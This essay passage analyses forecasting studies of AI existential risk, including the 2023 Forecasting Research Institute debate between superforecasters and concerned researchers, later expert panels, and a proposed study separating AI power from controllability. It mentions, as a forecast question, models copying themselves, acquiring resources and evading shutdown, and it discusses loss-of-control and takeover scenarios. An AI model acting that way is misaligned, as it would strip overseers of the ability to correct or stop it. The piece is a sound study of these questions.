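*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether arguments can change people's minds when they spend far more than a few minutes on them. The study, run for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023, brought together 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

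They forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. This narrow definition excludes permanent AI rule over billions of comfortable people, as well as a prosperous dictatorship that lasts forever.

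Over eight weeks of debate, the median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this change came from the debate itself. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. Yet each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other group would have put them. We can learn little from the size of the gap, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly. But the debate should have narrowed the gap more if misunderstanding had been its main cause.

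### Agreement about capability, disagreement about power

The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Yet their final forecasts of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160. This result seems to fit the control explanation very well, because the two groups agreed about how capable AI would become.

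But the two groups disagreed about power. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never". The concerned group also saw a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, while the sceptics put the chance at 2%.

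The sceptics expected capable AI to remain less powerful than people for several reasons. The last few per cent of tasks might include important ones that still need humans, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag behind software, and an AI needs some way to act in the physical world. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a capable system gains power only if people grant it. Many of the sceptics therefore reject the power premise, at least for this century, so the control explanation doesn't apply to them.

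Answers to the question about displacement also depend on views about both AI's power and its controllability. Even someone who expects superintelligence would answer "never" if they thought people would keep it as an obedient tool. Some sceptics did expect AI to remain a tool, or to be held in check by people or other AIs.

Doubt that AI will gain overwhelming power probably can't explain the whole gap between the two groups' forecasts. Suppose they disagreed only about whether this would happen by 2100, and the concerned group put the chance at 90%. The sceptics would have to put it at about 0.5% to reach their forecast of 0.12%, compared with the concerned group's 20%. That would be very low for people who are 90% sure that AI will outperform humans at nearly all cognitive work by 2100.

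Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to four long-term expectations:

- how long it will take for AI to far exceed humans in all relevant domains
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- whether killing every living person would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the dangers

The first is about power and its timing, the second is about alignment, and the fourth is partly about whether people can keep control by other means. The third matters less than the sceptics' arguments suggest. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, rather than nearly everyone, the sceptics' median was still only 1%, compared with 32% for the concerned group.

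Both groups also estimated the risk of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one of them would happen, and the sceptics gave 30%. The groups differed greatly on timing, with the concerned group putting most of this risk before 2100 and the sceptics spreading it over the whole period. One sceptic called a 1% risk "a high risk".

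The participants also forecast several outcomes for 2100 separately:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes human extinction | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| People's misuse of AI causes a large drop in well-being | 2% | 4% |

The groups' estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity on purpose differed by a factor of 600, while their estimates of the chance that people will use AI to do it differed by a factor of 17. The sceptics were slightly more worried than the concerned group that misuse would make life much worse. This is good evidence that Nielsen's worry about obedient AI doesn't explain the gap between these 22 people, although it may explain why others are pessimistic.

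### How much one answer would change a forecast

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. Their forecast will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. These figures are consistent because their average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, equals the present forecast: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

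Rosenberg and colleagues score such a question by how much uncertainty its answer should remove. The uncertainty in a forecast p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is zero for a forecast of 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. With logarithms to base 10, the uncertainty at 25% is 0.244. It would be 0.101 at 6.2% and 0.264 at 29.7%, so the expected uncertainty after the answer is 0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.264, or about 0.231. The question removes roughly 5% of the uncertainty, whereas a crystal ball that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it.

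At least half of the concerned participants had a question that was this informative for them, and at least half of the sceptics had one worth almost 10%. The score gives little weight to events that would be very alarming but hardly anyone expects.

The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment. One asked whether, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work. A panel chosen by the group would decide. A yes would lower the group's median forecast from 25% to 2%, as the control explanation predicts for pessimists.

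The sceptics' median forecast wouldn't change, but at 0.1% it has little room to fall, so this doesn't show that they consider alignment irrelevant. A better test is how they would respond to bad news. One question was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. A yes would raise the median sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the concerned group's. If the sceptics were calm only because they thought people could switch AI off, this finding should alarm them more. They could reply, as one of them did, that developers would respond to the finding by improving their safeguards.

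This was also the best shared crux, the question most likely to bring the two sides together. In a typical pair, the sceptic's forecast was 0.2% and the concerned participant's was 22.9%. Learning the answer would narrow this gap of 22.7 percentage points by an expected 1.2 points. Nearly all of the narrowing would come from a negative answer, which would reassure the concerned participant. If METR did find these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant's forecast would rise much more than the sceptic's.

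Each group said it would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. The concerned group's median forecast would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, but the median sceptic's forecast wouldn't change. The sceptics would respond most if superforecasters became more worried.

The two sides also begin from different defaults. Sceptics tend to list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list the things that must all go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has six items, each with a 70% chance. The sceptic's chance of extinction is then 0.7⁶, or about 12%. The concerned person gets 12% for survival, and so 88% for extinction. Two people could reach these different estimates while agreeing about how hard it is to control any particular AI.

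The individual figures are not robust. Participants spent no more than ten minutes on most of the crux questions. One question asked about two separate events in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. The concerned participants' median forecast of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37% in the quick version, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a similar question.

### Panels from 2025 and 2026

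The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. AGI here means AI that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. If it arrives, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

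These experts weren't chosen for being worried about AI, so the result doesn't mean that the two camps of 2023 now agree. But superforecasters as a group no longer expect AGI later than experts do. Seventy percent of superforecasters expect AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. People can evidently agree about when AGI will arrive and still disagree about whether it will be good, though an overall effect includes jobs and friendships as well as catastrophes.

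The next survey came closer to separating power from risk. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists forecast the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. They did this for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, which removes the earlier sceptics' objection about robots. The median expert's forecasts were:

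| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The speed of progress is a crux for the median expert, who considers a catastrophe this century five times as likely if progress is rapid. The effect of power may be larger, because AI that improves slowly until 2030 could still become superintelligent well before 2100. But this fivefold difference is small compared with the disagreement in 2023, when the sceptics' and the concerned group's estimates differed by a factor of more than 160. The comparison is rough because the estimates came from different people and used different definitions of catastrophe.

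Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would become large enough to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first. Barak and Yudkowsky similarly disagree about whether people will learn enough from early failures.

Testing the control explanation requires knowing how much forecasters disagree within one scenario, which a median doesn't show. If individual forecasts for the rapid scenario ranged from 0.1% to 60%, the panel would have to disagree about something other than the speed of progress. If they were all close to 10%, different expectations about speed would explain most of the disagreement.

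Other recent polls are less informative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a Harvard audience with AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%, and their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The Harvard audience's median was between 40% and 60%, but its members had chosen to attend an event about existential risk and answered a slightly differently worded question.

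Some surveys cover disasters much smaller than extinction. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that experts considered 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts. With practical safety measures, the number fell to five. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy, so we can infer little from this about extinction. It does show that many experts take dangers from obedient AI seriously. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which covers the same panel, one expert calls the concentration of power perhaps the most persistent risk, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it.

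### What a decisive study would ask

None of these studies compares beliefs about control among only the people who accept the power premise. One question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers comes fairly close. In the wording quoted in Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a prediction market page, respondents assume that human-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Their answers therefore measure optimism as well as pessimism. But human-level AI may not be nearly powerful enough to determine humanity's future, and the question doesn't ask whether people would still control it.

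Field could start with the existing data by excluding everyone who agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about. If the remaining respondents' answers about turning AIs off still correlated with their level of concern, control would matter separately from timing. However, only about 64 people would remain, and few of them would be safety researchers.

A better study would recruit optimists and pessimists who all expect AI to gain overwhelming power by about the same date. It would give everyone the same detailed scenario, including how quickly AI improves, and ask them to estimate the chance that people lose control. Participants would also say whether they count certain futures as catastrophes, such as one in which people live comfortably under an AI they can't overrule, or one in which conscious machines replace humans.

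The researchers would then ask everyone for two more forecasts. In one, participants would assume that a reliable method of control exists and that every developer uses it. In the other, they would assume that people have lost control for good. Suppose the optimists' forecast of catastrophe starts at 2% and the pessimists' at 60%. These invented results would point to different explanations:

| If control holds: optimists, pessimists | If control is lost: optimists, pessimists | What divides them |
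|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5% | 70%, 80% | Whether people will keep control |
| 1%, 50% | 70%, 80% | What people would do with obedient AI |
| 1%, 5% | 3%, 80% | How bad losing control would be |

If the two sides nearly agree once they make the same assumption about control, their original disagreement must have been about which assumption is true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and recommends estimating the chance of success for each of the most promising control strategies. To learn why the two sides make different assumptions, researchers could ask the study's participants for the same estimates, which would show whether they disagree about one particular method or about all of them.

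The researchers would also need to ask each question in more than one format. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of other unlikely events for comparison.
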